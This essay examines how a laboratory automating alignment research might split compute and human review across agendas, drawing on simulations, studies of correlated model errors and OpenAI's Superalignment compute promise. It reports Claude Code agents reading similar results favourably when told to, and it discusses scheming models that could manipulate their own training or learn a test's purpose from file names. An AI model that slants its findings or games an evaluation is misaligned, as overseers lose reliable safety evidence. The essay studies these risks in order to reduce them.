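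These errors also weaken some evidence about diminishing returns. In Weisberg and Muldoon's simulations, doubling the number of controls from 10 to 20 halved the median time to find both summits, but beyond about 30, each further group of ten made little difference. The share of significant squares explored, however, rose in proportion to the number of controls. Both results come from the faulty controls, so the figures mean little, but they illustrate how an extra searcher may add little if the community wants only the best approach and a lot if it wants to explore many good ones.

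Alexander and colleagues also distinguish between researchers working on different projects, which they call epistemic coordination, and researchers choosing projects in different ways, which they call cognitive diversity. A portfolio of agendas needs epistemic coordination, which identical researchers can provide. In one simulation, every scientist followed the same rule, borrowed from the movement of animal groups, which kept them from crowding each other. In groups of more than about 30, mavericks no longer outperformed them. Copies of one model can therefore pursue different agendas, provided that their instructions make them take account of what the other copies are working on.

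Weisberg and Muldoon's critics disagree about what the landscape represents. Pöyhönen (2016), in *Value of cognitive diversity in science*, argues that Alexander and colleagues treat the highest summit as the solution to a single problem, when it should represent the most productive of several complementary approaches. Scientists who all rushed to that summit would score well for speed but leave the other approaches unexplored. In Pöyhönen's own model, cognitive diversity and learning from others help only when problems are hard enough.

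For choosing among alignment agendas, Pöyhönen's reading seems more accurate if the agendas complement one another, while the reading Pöyhönen attributes to Alexander and colleagues fits better if one agenda would be enough on its own. Either way, the model assumes that all scientists agree on the height of every square, but researchers from different alignment agendas don't. The landscape therefore describes methods within one agenda better than it describes the choice between agendas.

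### When everyone takes the same AI advice

*Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin, 2026) simulates what happens to a research community when its members ask an AI system for advice. The simulation again measures the variety of methods used on a single problem.

In the simulations, each of 100 researchers has a strategy made up of 20 yes-or-no decisions. In drug development, for example, one decision might be whether to use a certain prediction method, and another whether to recruit patients in a certain way. The value of each decision depends on five others in some simulations and nine in others, so the same choice can help one researcher and hurt another. The AI system can advise on only ten of the decisions, the "computational" ones.

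In each round, a researcher does one of three things:

- With a probability of 10% or 20%, they look at the most successful colleague they are connected to and copy that person's whole strategy.
- Otherwise, they may ask the AI system about the computational decisions. How often they do so varies between communities, from about one time in eight to seven in eight.
- If they do neither, they change one decision within their own expertise, which covers 5, 10 or 15 of the 20.

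They keep a change only if it improves their results, but a failed attempt still uses up the round. Fazelpour and colleagues ran each combination of settings 1,000 times and compared it with the same community without AI.

The simplest adviser gives everyone the computational decisions of whichever researcher is currently doing best. This uniform advice helped when the computational and other decisions formed nearly separate problems and researchers asked for it in moderation. When the two kinds of decisions depended more on each other, it brought negligible benefits at best, and heavy use made the community worse off than having no AI. The advice reduced the variety of strategies in every setting, by 25% on average. This loss of variety was not harmful by itself, since it came with better results when the problems were nearly separate.

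Fazelpour and colleagues identify two ways uniform advice does harm. Researchers may all adopt a good combination before anyone has found a better one. Or they may reject the advice because it doesn't suit the rest of their strategy, wasting a round they could have spent exploring. Communities with broad expertise could lose the most. When each researcher could explore 15 decisions alone, uniform advice produced early gains that often turned into losses by the end.

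Two other advisers were meant to preserve variety. The randomised adviser passes on the computational decisions of a random researcher from the top tenth. The tailored adviser looks at the person's whole strategy and recommends the single computational change that would improve it most. Tailored advice helped in many settings where uniform advice was useless or harmful, and at low rates of use it kept variety about as high as it was without AI, or slightly higher. Randomised advice had much the same limits as uniform advice, because a solution that suits a randomly chosen top performer can still be wrong for the person who asked. Randomised advice did slightly better than tailored advice only when the two halves were completely separate.

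The tailored adviser also made smaller changes than the others, which could have explained its success. Fazelpour and colleagues therefore tested an adviser that copied all ten computational decisions from whichever colleague's decisions best fitted the person asking. It also substantially outperformed uniform advice, so fit matters even when the adviser changes a whole block of decisions at once.

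The tailored adviser in Fazelpour and colleagues' study had a large advantage because it had complete information about the person's strategy and how well each possible change would work. A version that sometimes recommended a random change did only slightly worse, but it still had complete information about the strategy. The researchers receiving the advice also had an advantage, because they could tell at once whether a suggestion helped. In alignment, a misleading suggestion might look like an improvement for years.

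If anything similar holds for agendas, laboratories should be wary of advice that ignores an agenda's assumptions. A benchmark method that works well for training against measured failures might be useless to an interpretability researcher who doubts that good behaviour in tests shows anything about safety. Picking at random among the ten best benchmark methods would not help that researcher either. A model would have to reason from the agenda's assumptions, and the weak results on TASTE give little reason to expect it could do this as well as the tailored adviser in the simulation.

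The simulation also gives some support to dividing work between people and AI agents. Tailored advice helped more when the simulated researchers focused their own exploration on decisions the AI system could not help with. This resembles the hope that automation will free alignment researchers to work on unscored problems, but the simulated researchers shifted their focus because Fazelpour and colleagues programmed them to.

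### Short deadlines

Someone who expects dangerously capable AI within two years may accept the general case for spreading effort and still want to concentrate it, because the weaker agendas have no time to produce results. Several of these models support that view. In the two-agenda example with a scale of 30, A should get everything if the laboratory can spend fewer than about 21 units before the deadline. Fully connected groups of doctors reached agreement about 100 times faster than rings, and groups of 100 lost almost no accuracy. Uniform AI advice produced substantial early gains even in communities it later harmed. Wu and O'Connor (2023) warn in *How should we promote transient diversity in science?* that measures to preserve diversity can do harm when they stop a community from agreeing quickly on a successful theory.

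Kitcher's analysis of rival theories makes the role of urgency explicit. Let q₁ and q₂ be the probabilities that two theories are true, with q₁ slightly larger and the two adding up to 1. If everyone works on the true theory from the start, the community gains u₁. If everyone works on the false one, it loses the same amount. If the community divides its labour and finds out which theory is right, it gains a smaller amount, u₂. Let p be the chance that the true theory overcomes its current problems when enough people work on it. Dividing is better when

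p × u₂ > (q₁ − q₂) × u₁

If the odds are 55 to 45 and p is 0.5, dividing effort is better when u₂ is more than a fifth of u₁. Urgency lowers u₂ relative to u₁, because settling the question takes time the community could have spent developing the right theory.

The objection also leaves out the possibility that backing the wrong theory loses more than backing the right one gains. Kitcher assumes in the inequality that the two amounts are equal. If the loss is twice the gain, backing the more likely theory at odds of 55 to 45 has a negative expected value, and dividing effort is better however small u₂ is. A laboratory that bases the safety of a very powerful system on the wrong agenda could lose far more than twice what the right one would gain.

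The amount of effort a laboratory can put in before the deadline also matters more than the number of months. The April agents did 800 hours of research in five days. If agents can do most of the work, a laboratory could pass the 21-unit threshold even on a short timeline. This argument is weaker for work that depends on long experiments or a few human specialists, because extra agents will not speed up that work much.

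A laboratory also doesn't need to know the deadline to divide its effort well. In the example, the best allocation gives A about 21 more units than B, whatever the total. The laboratory can therefore put its first 21 units into A and split every later unit equally between A and B, and its allocation will be the best possible whenever the deadline arrives. If B is slower, so that its ceiling before the deadline is 0.15 instead of 0.3, the gap should grow to about 42 units. With 100 units in total, B would still get 29, and the chance of success would be 0.64, compared with 0.58 for A alone.

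This rule assumes that a unit of effort is worth as much late as early. That may be false for agent foundations, where a theorist might need years to find the right definition and other people might need more years to build on it. If the deadline is too close for that, the laboratory should give agent foundations little or nothing. If there is just enough time, agent foundations has to start first, even though the rule would give effort first to the agenda more likely to succeed.

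## Whether agendas run by one model are separate bets

Spreading effort across agendas protects a laboratory less if they tend to fail for the same reason. Suppose two agendas each have a 50% chance of producing a method that works, and one success is enough. If their failures are independent, the chance of at least one success is 75%. If the failures have a correlation of 0.5, the chance falls to 62.5%. If the agendas always fail together, it is 50%, the same as with one agenda.

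Agendas that start from different assumptions ought to fail for different reasons, but a single model can carry the same mistake into all of them. Suppose the model wrongly assumes that a deceptive system will contradict itself when someone rephrases a question. Copies working on interpretability would train a probe on transcripts with such contradictions. Copies working on oversight would teach judges to look for them, those working on benchmarks would count them, and those working on theory would build them into a definition of deception. The copies in all four agendas would then judge a system honest if it lied consistently. Assigning the copies different research directions might not help, because they can use very different methods and still share the mistake.

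Shared mistakes do not always make splitting less useful. In the earlier example, at most one of the two agendas could succeed, so the chance of success was the sum of their individual chances. A shared mistake would lower that sum, but giving agenda B to an equally good second model would not raise it. Independence matters when agendas are supposed to back each other up, or when a laboratory treats their agreement as evidence that a system is safe.

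### Correlated evidence in a safety assessment

Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with agreement as evidence. They assume that the research agents are not scheming, and argue that automated research could still mislead a laboratory badly:

1. Before deploying a new generation of agents, a laboratory needs an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the new agents are not scheming. The estimate has to be well calibrated and also show low risk.
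2. Nobody can measure directly how a very capable system will behave when it could cause serious harm. The assessment therefore has to combine indirect results, such as honesty tests, probes and experiments on model organisms.
3. The uncertainties in these results are correlated, and people are bad at judging how strongly.
4. Automation makes the resulting errors harder to catch than they are in human research.
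5. If the assessment is too optimistic, the laboratory may discover this only after deploying a dangerous system.

If all five premises hold, the laboratory could be badly overconfident even though every individual result is correct up to its stated uncertainty.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise. Bowkis and colleagues trace the correlation to three sources: agents that share weights, training data and a training process; human reviewers who share biases; and research that relies on the same concepts and methods. They imagine ten papers that each suggest the next model is not scheming, but all rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave.

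A shared assumption can make it much more likely that every paper is misleading. Suppose, for illustration, that each of ten papers has a 20% chance of being misleading. If the papers are independent, the chance that all ten are misleading is about one in ten million. But if they share an assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, and all ten are misleading if it is, that chance rises to about 10%, even though each paper's individual chance can still be 20%.

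The correlation can also change suddenly. If a new model learns to manipulate its own training, every paper that ruled this out becomes unreliable at once. Relying on a few key papers would make the correlations easier to track, but someone would have to choose those papers, and an agent may be no better at choosing them than at tracking the correlations.

Bowkis and colleagues give reasons but no measurements for the fourth premise. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Agents may also make mistakes that a human researcher would be unlikely to make, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. They may produce too much for people to review carefully, or use arguments that people can't follow. Human researchers also share teachers, methods and fashions, so whether automated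 research is more correlated than human research is an empirical question.

### What ten correlated estimates are worth

A standard formula shows how quickly correlation reduces the value of extra estimates. Take N estimates of the same quantity, each with variance σ², and let every pair have correlation r. The variance of their average is

(σ² / N) × (1 + (N − 1)r)

An average of n independent estimates has variance σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent estimates:

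n = N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

Ten estimates with a pairwise correlation of 0.5 count as about 1.8 independent estimates (10/5.5), and with a correlation of 0.1 they count as 5.3. Adding estimates can't raise the effective number above 1/r, where r is the correlation, so with a correlation of 0.5 even a thousand count as fewer than two independent ones.

The formula describes averages of equally correlated estimates, so it is only an analogy for agendas, which do not all estimate the same number. It can also make a portfolio look safer than it is. In the example of the ten papers, the errors have a correlation of 0.44, so the papers count as two independent ones under the formula. Two independent papers would both mislead in 4% of cases, but all ten of these papers mislead together in 10%.

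Bowkis and colleagues point out that results can be dependent even when no two of them are correlated. Suppose three results have four equally likely outcomes: all three are wrong, only the first is wrong, only the second is wrong, or only the third is wrong. Each result is then wrong half the time, and any two are independent of each other. Yet all three are wrong a quarter of the time, twice as often as they would be if all three were independent.

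Something similar happens with real models. Josef Chen's *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) compared 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. Every model failed on the same 17 problems (5.2%), while a statistical model based on the correlations between pairs of models predicted about 2%. The size of the gap is uncertain because 17 problems is a small number. The result still suggests that a laboratory should count how often all its sources fail together, as well as how often two of them do.

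### A different model for each agenda

An obvious remedy is to give each agenda to a model from a different developer. The philosophers Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) make a broader case for variety in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*. They expect deep breakthroughs to come from diverse groups of AI agents rather than from one superintelligent system, and they draw on the research on divided labour discussed in the previous section.

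Singer and Garzino Demo distinguish three ways to make agents differ. The easiest is to add randomness to a single model's outputs. Another is to give copies of the model different perspectives, such as an economist's or a political theorist's. The deepest differences come from using models with different training data or architectures. Singer and Garzino Demo do not think a model can check itself properly by playing devil's advocate, because a critic with the same weights generally has the same gaps in its knowledge. They expect the errors of models with different architectures to be far less correlated, but they report no experiment that tests this.

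Measurements on existing models are discouraging. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) covers rough numerical estimates by small models, and *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) covers forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The formula gives these effective numbers:

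| Study | Answers combined | Average error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9, from seven families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *Shared Item-Level Error* | 30, from different models | 0.59 | 1.65 |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | 3, from different developers | 0.77 | 1.2 |

Using different models helps a little. Thirty answers from one small model would count as only 1.1 independent answers. But in Kohli's panel, errors were more correlated between Claude and Gemini (0.60) than between two OpenAI models (0.44). Keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the effective number of independent judges to 1.9. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, while independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have been wrong when they all agreed.

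People seem to be more independent than models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. The gap could widen as models improve, since Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors.

Even a real drop in correlation may not make shared mistakes much rarer. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models both accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation r, the chance that both accept a given false claim is

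p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models from one family each accept 10% of false claims, with a correlation of 0.36, both accept the same false claim 4.2% of the time. Replacing the second with a model from another family that lowers the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 3.3%. But if the new model accepts 15% of false claims, the figure at that lower correlation is 4.3%, which is no better than with the original pair.

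Gorbett and colleagues used probes to test whether 15 open-weight models internally treated claims as true. With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but lowered the rate of shared errors only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other kind, the correlation also fell, but the rate of shared errors rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

All these studies use short questions with known answers, and designing a research programme might produce different errors. Most also compare brands of broadly similar language models, so they don't show whether a model with a radically different architecture would make more independent errors. A laboratory may, however, struggle to find such a model that does research as well as its own best one.

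Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, studied something closer to the choice of agendas. They took 11,683 published papers, reconstructed the earlier work behind each, and asked nine models from several developers for a new idea based on the same earlier work. Only 12% of the human ideas set out to connect separate lines of work, compared with 47% to 64% of each model's ideas.

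The instructions, which were to look for research gaps across the papers supplied, may explain part of this difference. Still, all nine models tended to combine existing methods. If models have a similar tendency in alignment research, giving each of the four agendas to a different developer's model could still bias all four toward combining existing methods.

### Varied analyses with the same verdict

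An experiment on AI coding agents is more encouraging about variety, but it also shows why variety may not be enough. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) took a task from a study in which 73 human teams analysed the same data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. They gave it to Claude Code and Codex 20 times each, with identical instructions and no memory of earlier runs.

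The agents did not all settle on one analysis. Claude Code produced 1,058 usable estimates and Codex 359, while 20 randomly chosen human teams produced 342 analyses. The agents' estimates were mostly close to the human ones. Alizadeh and colleagues then compared individual analyses on 174 decisions, such as which countries to include. They measured similarity as the number of decisions two analyses shared, divided by the number that either of them used:

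| Analyses compared | Median similarity |
|---|---|
| Two by Codex | 0.70 |
| Claude Code and Codex | 0.55 |
| Two by Claude Code | about 0.45 |
| Two by human teams | about 0.45 |
| Codex and a human team | 0.45 |
| Claude Code and a human team | 0.38 |

Adding Claude Code to a set of Codex analyses would make the set more varied, but adding Codex to a set of Claude Code analyses probably would not, because a Claude Code analysis typically resembled one by Codex more than another by Claude Code. Both agents rarely included Eastern Europe, and when they combined several policy questions into a single scale, their results differed from human results in the same direction.

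The most important result for a safety assessment came when Alizadeh and colleagues told the agents to explore defensible approaches and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis. Claude Code's estimates hardly changed, but the share of its runs that concluded in favour of the hypothesis rose from 10% to 90%, compared with a rise from 15% to 25% for Codex. Ten of Claude Code's 20 conclusions under the original instructions cited a preset rule for what would count as support. Only two did under the new instructions, which left most runs free to read similar numbers more favourably.

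An alignment laboratory could make this mistake unintentionally if a manager asks copies of one model to find evidence that a training method works. The copies might run 20 very different experiments and interpret all of them too generously. Having someone else set the criteria for success before the agents see any results should help, and it costs far less than using a second model. A second model may be most useful for interpreting the results, since Claude Code and Codex responded so differently to the same instruction.

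### Different reading matter

A laboratory could also keep one model and change what its copies read. The August agents all started from a shared literature survey, which may have made them more alike. In *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs*, Wang, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of reading by having ten open-weight models generate 45,000 research ideas on 15 machine learning topics. The models received either a topic alone or a topic with the titles and abstracts of eight papers, which the researchers selected in five ways.

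Ideas based on the same eight papers were 6% to 18% less varied than ideas written without papers. When Wang and colleagues pooled ideas based on different sets of papers, four of the five selection methods gave 10% to 18% more variety than using no papers. Models released in 2025 showed this advantage, but on average their 2026 successors did not, mainly because the newer models produced more varied ideas without papers. Different sets of papers still gave about as much variety as before, so a laboratory that now gives every agent the same survey would probably get more varied ideas by giving each agent different papers.

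The order of the papers also mattered. When the order was shuffled, whichever paper came first accounted for 22% to 35% of the measured influence on an idea, compared with an equal share of 12.5%. Shuffling the reading list for each agent would at least stop the same paper from getting this advantage every time.

However, Wang and colleagues measured variety by how far apart the texts of the ideas were, and two ideas can use different words and still rely on the same assumption. Agents working on different agendas would read different papers anyway, and a copy that has read only agent foundations may propose different projects from one that has read only interpretability. But the two copies have the same weights, so they may misjudge evidence in the same way. Giving copies different papers to read therefore seems more useful for producing varied proposals than for checking results independently.

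### People leading some agendas

People differ from a model, and from one another, in more ways than a reading list can provide. Li, Zoumpoulis and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building*, compared 25 language models with 73 human scholars, of whom 13 were senior researchers and 60 were doctoral students. The participants predicted which features of academic papers, such as the authors' gender or the type of journal, go with discussing racial or gender inequality. They also wrote theories to explain their predictions. A score of 1 meant perfect agreement with the patterns in the data, and 0 was the level expected from guessing:

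| Prediction | Average person | Average model | People combined | Models combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race, single features | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Gender, single features | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Race, pairs of features | 0.13 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.53 |
| Gender, pairs of features | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |

On single features, combining predictions helped people more than it helped models, even when the groups were the same size. People's predictions were on average 86% more varied than the models'. But the combined human score was clearly higher only for single features related to race. On pairs of features related to race, the average model beat the average person by more than the variety in human predictions could make up for.

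The theories differed even more. Depending on the task, a clustering program placed 92% to 100% of the models' explanations in one dense group, compared with 10% to 32% of the human ones. After seeing the real results, people tended to revise their theories more if their predictions had been less accurate. The models revised theirs more overall, but how much they revised didn't depend on how wrong they had been.

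Including people did not remove every shared mistake. Only 18 of the 98 participants realised that the share of female authors helps to predict whether a paper discusses race, although it was among the strongest predictors. Both people and models tended to look for predictors among features related to race.

These results seem to conflict with those of Alizadeh and colleagues, who found that agents can match human variety and who consider careless interpretation the bigger danger. The results may differ because Alizadeh's coding agents received a hypothesis and chose how to test it, while Li's participants had to explain why a pattern exists. The assumptions behind an alignment agenda are more like explanations, so Li's study is probably the better guide to agendas and Alizadeh's the better guide to methods.

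Li and colleagues also give reason to doubt that a team of different models would be varied enough, since their 25 models were much more alike than the people were. Singer and Garzino Demo, who regard uniformity as a design choice that developers can avoid, could reply that nobody had built those models to differ or rewarded them for it. Li and colleagues suggest combining one strong model with several people, but have not tested this. They also describe their work as a single case study, in a format that may have suited the models.

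Naming a person as head of an agenda will not be enough if agents make all the later decisions. In the August study, Chen and colleagues gave five agents different human ideas to start from, and the extra variety faded within about 20 methods. *IdeaTaste* (2026), which compares ideas from AI agents with those in recent human papers, also suggests that people should stay involved in the details. The agents covered the human researchers' directions but usually proposed different ideas within them. A human lead would therefore have to keep choosing approaches and interpreting results, and should form a view before asking the model for advice. Otherwise the lead may adopt the model's answer, as most participants in the farming trial did.

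### The costs of independence

Singer and Garzino Demo expect diverse AI teams to be cheap because they avoid interpersonal conflict and can work in parallel. They are probably right about computing costs. Repeating the April experiment with another developer's model might cost about $18,000, as the original did, plus the cost of adapting the tools and monitors to that model. But specialists would also have to check the second set of results, and their time is already scarce.

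If the second model is weaker, the laboratory also loses quality. Josef Chen found that combining models rarely beats the best single one on tasks with checkable answers, unless there is a way to tell which model to trust on each question. The loss may be acceptable in a safety assessment, where the second model only has to catch mistakes, but it is harder to accept when that model has to produce the research.

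If a laboratory assigns a weaker model to one agenda, such as agent foundations, and the agenda produces little, a funder may blame the agenda rather than the model and cut its budget. To find out which is responsible, the laboratory could swap models between agendas for part of the work and see whether the poor results follow the model or stay with the agenda.

Human leadership costs far more per hour than an AI agent. At $150 an hour, a researcher who works 2,000 hours a year costs $300,000, which would pay for 75,000 hours of an agent at $4 an hour, excluding the cost of experiments. A laboratory can't afford to have people lead everything, so it has to decide where their independence from the model matters most.

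Before running a set of experiments in several agendas, an AI developer could ask two copies of its own model, a model from another developer and a few specialists to predict the results. It could then count how often each combination is wrong about the same experiment. If the two developers' models are wrong together almost as often as the two copies are, the other developer's model is a poor check and the money is better spent on people.

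Such a test can only include claims that an experiment can settle soon, so it would not reveal a shared mistake about what agency is or how a superintelligence would behave. The best protection against a mistake of that kind may be to fund a person who rejects the shared assumption and can run an agenda without it.

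## Rules for dividing compute and human attention

Whoever leads each agenda, the laboratory still has to decide how much model usage, compute and reviewing time it gets. Managers could decide case by case, but a rising score or a model's habits are less likely to sway them if they wrote down a rule beforehand, and other people can check whether they kept to it. They have at least five rules to choose from:

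| Rule | Procedure | What the laboratory has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | Divide resources by the number of agendas | Which agendas belong on the list |
| Expected marginal return | Put each unit where it would add most to the chance of success | How promising each agenda is and how fast its returns diminish |
| Reserved shares | Guarantee each agenda a minimum, then divide the rest by another rule | Which agendas qualify and how large the minimum should be |
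| Exploration bonus | Favour agendas with good results, plus a bonus for those with few tries | A comparable grade for every finished project |
| Partial lottery | Reject weak proposals and draw winners from the rest | Which proposals are good enough |

### Equal shares

A laboratory that divides its resources equally doesn't have to judge which agenda is better, so a model's rankings or a missing score can't distort the result. In the earlier two-agenda example, where A could reach a 60% chance of success and B 30%, equal shares give a total chance of 0.73, compared with 0.74 for the best possible split.

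The weakness of an equal split is that it depends on how the agendas are listed. If eight worthless agendas join A and B, each of the ten gets ten units of effort and the chance of success drops to 0.26, compared with 0.58 from backing A alone. A's supporters can also cut B's share from a half to a quarter by presenting their work as three agendas. A laboratory that lets its model sort the research into agendas therefore gives the model some control over the budget, even though an equal split seems to leave no room for judgement.

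### Shares by expected marginal return

This is the rule behind the 60–40 split in the example. To apply it, real laboratories have to guess each agenda's ceiling, its chance of success with unlimited effort. Suppose a laboratory judges A correctly but may be wrong about B, whose true ceiling is 0.3:

| B's ceiling, as the laboratory judges it | Resulting split (A to B) | Actual chance of success |
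|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 50 to 50 | 0.73 |
| 0.3 | 60 to 40 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 77 to 23 | 0.71 |
| 0.05 | 87 to 13 | 0.67 |
| 0.02 | 100 to 0 | 0.58 |

Underestimating B by a factor of three loses two or three percentage points, while excluding B loses 16. Rough estimates are good enough here, as long as nobody puts a live agenda's chances close to zero.

An agenda without scores is the most likely to get an estimate close to zero. A forecaster can extrapolate from last quarter's scores for benchmark work, but agent foundations has no scores to extrapolate from, and a cautious forecaster may treat "no measured progress" as "no prospect of progress". If a model makes the forecasts, any consistent bias it has against an agenda will reduce that agenda's share of the budget. Forecasts can also be too high, because no early result will contradict an enthusiast who gives agent foundations a 60% ceiling.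 In the example, the loss from that mistake is only one percentage point, but it would be larger if B could not work at all.

### What a reserved share buys

A reserved share protects a laboratory against the one large mistake in that table, which is giving everything to A. Reserving ten units for B captures nearly half of the possible gain over that allocation.

The reserve can also be worthwhile when the laboratory doubts that B is any good. Setting aside the ten units loses less than one percentage point if B turns out to be worthless, and gains almost eight if B's ceiling is 0.3. The reserve is therefore worthwhile if there is more than about a one in ten chance that B is that good.

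This result depends on returns diminishing quickly. If the scale in the example is 100 instead of 30, the same reserve loses 2.3 points when B is worthless and gains only half a point when B is good, so the laboratory would have to be about 81% sure that B is good to justify the reserve. A small reserve also does little for an agenda that needs a critical mass of effort.

Guaranteeing 5% of the budget to each of ten agendas commits half of it, and guaranteeing 1% to each of the roughly 70 agendas in Arb Research's review would commit 70%. So a laboratory would probably have to reserve shares for a few broad groups of agendas and let specialists divide each share further.

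A model's preferences can still affect the work inside a reserve. Copies assigned to agent foundations might spend the reserve proving easy theorems about existing definitions, or propose a benchmark project with a theoretical introduction. The budget would still show the agenda receiving its full share, so somebody who knows the agenda has to read a sample of the projects to check whether they belong there.

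### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023, OpenAI promised something close to a reserved share of compute when it set up Superalignment, a team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. The team planned to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher and run it on vast amounts of compute. OpenAI wrote in *Introducing Superalignment* that, over four years, it would put 20% of the compute it had obtained so far into the problem.

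Less than a year later, OpenAI disbanded the team. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work who said it never received anything close to 20%. Its regular allocation, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter, was far smaller, and senior managers routinely rejected its requests for "flex" compute, extra capacity for new projects between budget meetings. One source said the shortage held back the team's more ambitious ideas. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. In 2026, Tech Brew summarised a *New Yorker* investigation that put the team's share at around 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware.

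The promise was vague. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% at first with most of the compute in the final year. The percentage applied to the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so if the company's compute grew tenfold, 5% a year of the old amount would be 0.5% of the new total.

It was also unclear who the compute was for. OpenAI called the new team its "chief basic research bet" but expected many teams to contribute. In 2024, the US Senate's *Letter to OpenAI* asked what steps the company would take to dedicate the 20%, or else what percentage it was dedicating. NDTV reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive, then described the commitment as covering "safety efforts across the entire company". On the loosest reading, OpenAI has until July 2027 to keep its promise, though the team it announced at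 the same time no longer exists.

Kahn's sources also said that the co-founder Ilya Sutskever was the only member of the team with enough influence to argue successfully for its compute. He stopped directing the team after he voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023. Five sources said the shortages then got worse, and another said they had existed from the start. If a team needs a powerful advocate to get its compute, that compute isn't reserved in practice.

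This is only one case, and it rests largely on anonymous accounts. The team was also competing with commercial products as well as other research, so a reserve that only protects one alignment agenda from another might meet less resistance. Still, the case is strong evidence that announcing a percentage is not enough. A laboratory that meant to keep its promise could state it as a share of current compute, measured every quarter in hours on a named class of processor. It could release those hours automatically and publish how many the agenda used. The reserve should also include access to the laboratory's best model and a fixed number of reviewing hours. Otherwise an agenda could receive its full percentage in old processors and have nobody to check the results.

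### Exploration bonuses

In a bandit problem, a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown payouts and learns about each only by playing it. Someone who always plays the machine with the best record may abandon a better one after a few unlucky tries, like the doctors in Zollman's model who gave up on the new drug. Bandit algorithms reduce this risk by adding a bonus for uncertainty. In one standard version, the next project goes to the agenda with the highest value of

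average grade + √(2 ln t / n)

Grades run from 0 to 1, t is the number of projects so far, and n is the number in that agenda.

Suppose A's projects earn an average grade of 0.7 and B's earn 0.4. After 90 projects on A and ten on B, A's value is 0.7 + 0.32 = 1.02 and B's is 0.4 + 0.96 = 1.36, so B gets the next project. If the laboratory used this rule from the start, B would get about 22 of the first 100 projects but only about 156 of the first 10,000. B would always get another project eventually, but its share would shrink as the evidence against it accumulated. This reallocation would be justified if the grades measured promise accurately.

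The rule fails for an agenda without scores, and how it fails depends on how the laboratory records the missing grades. If it records each one as zero, the algorithm treats B as a constant failure and gives it about nine of the first 100 projects. If it leaves ungraded projects out of the count, B's bonus never shrinks and the algorithm can go on choosing B forever. Having a model or a panel supply the missing grades avoids both problems, but the allocation then depends again on the grader's preferences. The usual algorithms also assume that grades arrive soon after each try and that an agenda's quality stays the same, but theoretical work may take years to judge, and an agenda that was hopeless with last year's agents may be feasible with this year's.

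Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, propose a related idea for science in general. In their market design, which the paper does not test, people and AI agents trade research ideas, and AI critics stake compute credits on whether a proposal is sound and practical. Tomašev and colleagues worry that AI systems will think too much alike, and that agents trained where success is easy to compute will favour whatever is easy to measure. They therefore suggest that the market could reward "non-consensus research directions" by paying a premium for proposals that challenge established views if experiments later support them. They acknowledge that the laboratory would have to balance this variety against the need to drop unpromising work.

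The condition on the premium is a problem for alignment because an agenda whose claims nobody can yet test would never qualify for it, however far the agenda departed from the consensus. If the critics are all copies of one model, the consensus is that model's opinion, and an agent could earn the premium by proposing something the model finds odd.

A simpler bonus would be larger for agendas that receive less effort across the whole field, regardless of how a model rates them. Published estimates of staff numbers, such as Arb Research's, would be a crude first measure of that effort. A model could not easily influence this bonus, and an agenda would not need a score to receive it. However, some agendas are small because they are bad, so the laboratory would still need a minimum standard for the work.

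### Evidence from funding lotteries

Some science funders use lotteries because expert panels are poor at ranking good proposals. Fang and Casadevall (2016), in *Research Funding*, argued that panels cannot accurately pick out the best proposals, so reviewers should identify a strong group and the funder should draw from it at random. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* describes this as a two-step lottery, in which reviewers remove the weak projects but do not rank the rest. *The troubles with peer review for allocating research funding* describes another version, in which the funder supports the top proposals outright and uses the draw only for the middle group.

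Lotteries seem to be a good way to choose among alignment proposals, since the TASTE raters' first rankings agreed only slightly more often than they would by chance. When rankings are that unreliable, choosing at random loses little accuracy and removes any consistent bias from the final choice.

New Zealand's Health Research Council has awarded its Explorer Grants by lottery since 2013. *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding* (Liu, Choy and colleagues, 2020) describes the council as the first major government funder to do so. More detailed figures come from Britain and Germany.

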